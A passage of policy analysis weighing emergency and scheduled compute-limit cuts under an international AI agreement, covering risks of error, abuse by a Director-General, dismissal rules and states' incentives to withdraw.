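Fast procedures can produce mistakes. If researchers cannot say whether k is 2 or 50, a council acting within weeks may set a bad limit. It might stop valuable work, such as training medical models, because of a risk that turns out to be small. The usual reply is that a cut can be temporary, while a dangerous model may be impossible to recall once its developer has released it for download. This is persuasive for one four-month cut but less so for a series of them, since a company with idle data centres loses money every month and may shut down a project for good. The agreement should therefore bar the Director-General from renewing an emergency cut on the same evidence.

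Abuse is a more serious worry. A limit that applies equally to everyone can still hurt one country more than another. For example, a tenfold cut favours the country with more efficient algorithms, or with more large models trained before the agreement. The Director-General might also lower the limit just before a particular company started an important training run, which the technical body would know about because developers have to report runs in advance.

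Published reasons and a review by outside experts would make bias harder to hide, but the review would come after the damage was done. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the Council can dismiss the Director-General only by consensus, so a government that suspected bias could not force a dismissal alone. Letting either major power end an emergency cut after, say, 45 days would protect such a government better, but a government acting in bad faith could end a justified cut just as early.

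States may also refuse to join. Finke argues that governments' views of AI's risks and benefits are likely to change faster than their views in other fields, so they will want a realistic way out. They are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little control. An agreement that is slow to change but includes the United States and China would restrain AI development more than a faster one that includes neither.

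The automatic schedule answers much of this objection, because governments can see every number before they ratify and no rival can later outvote them on it. But a government that changes its mind would have to persuade the other major power to stop the schedule, or give notice and leave. A slower schedule would make a change of mind less likely. Halving the limit each year would be less demanding for both countries than cutting it to a third, but with k = 10 it would let effective compute grow fivefold a year.
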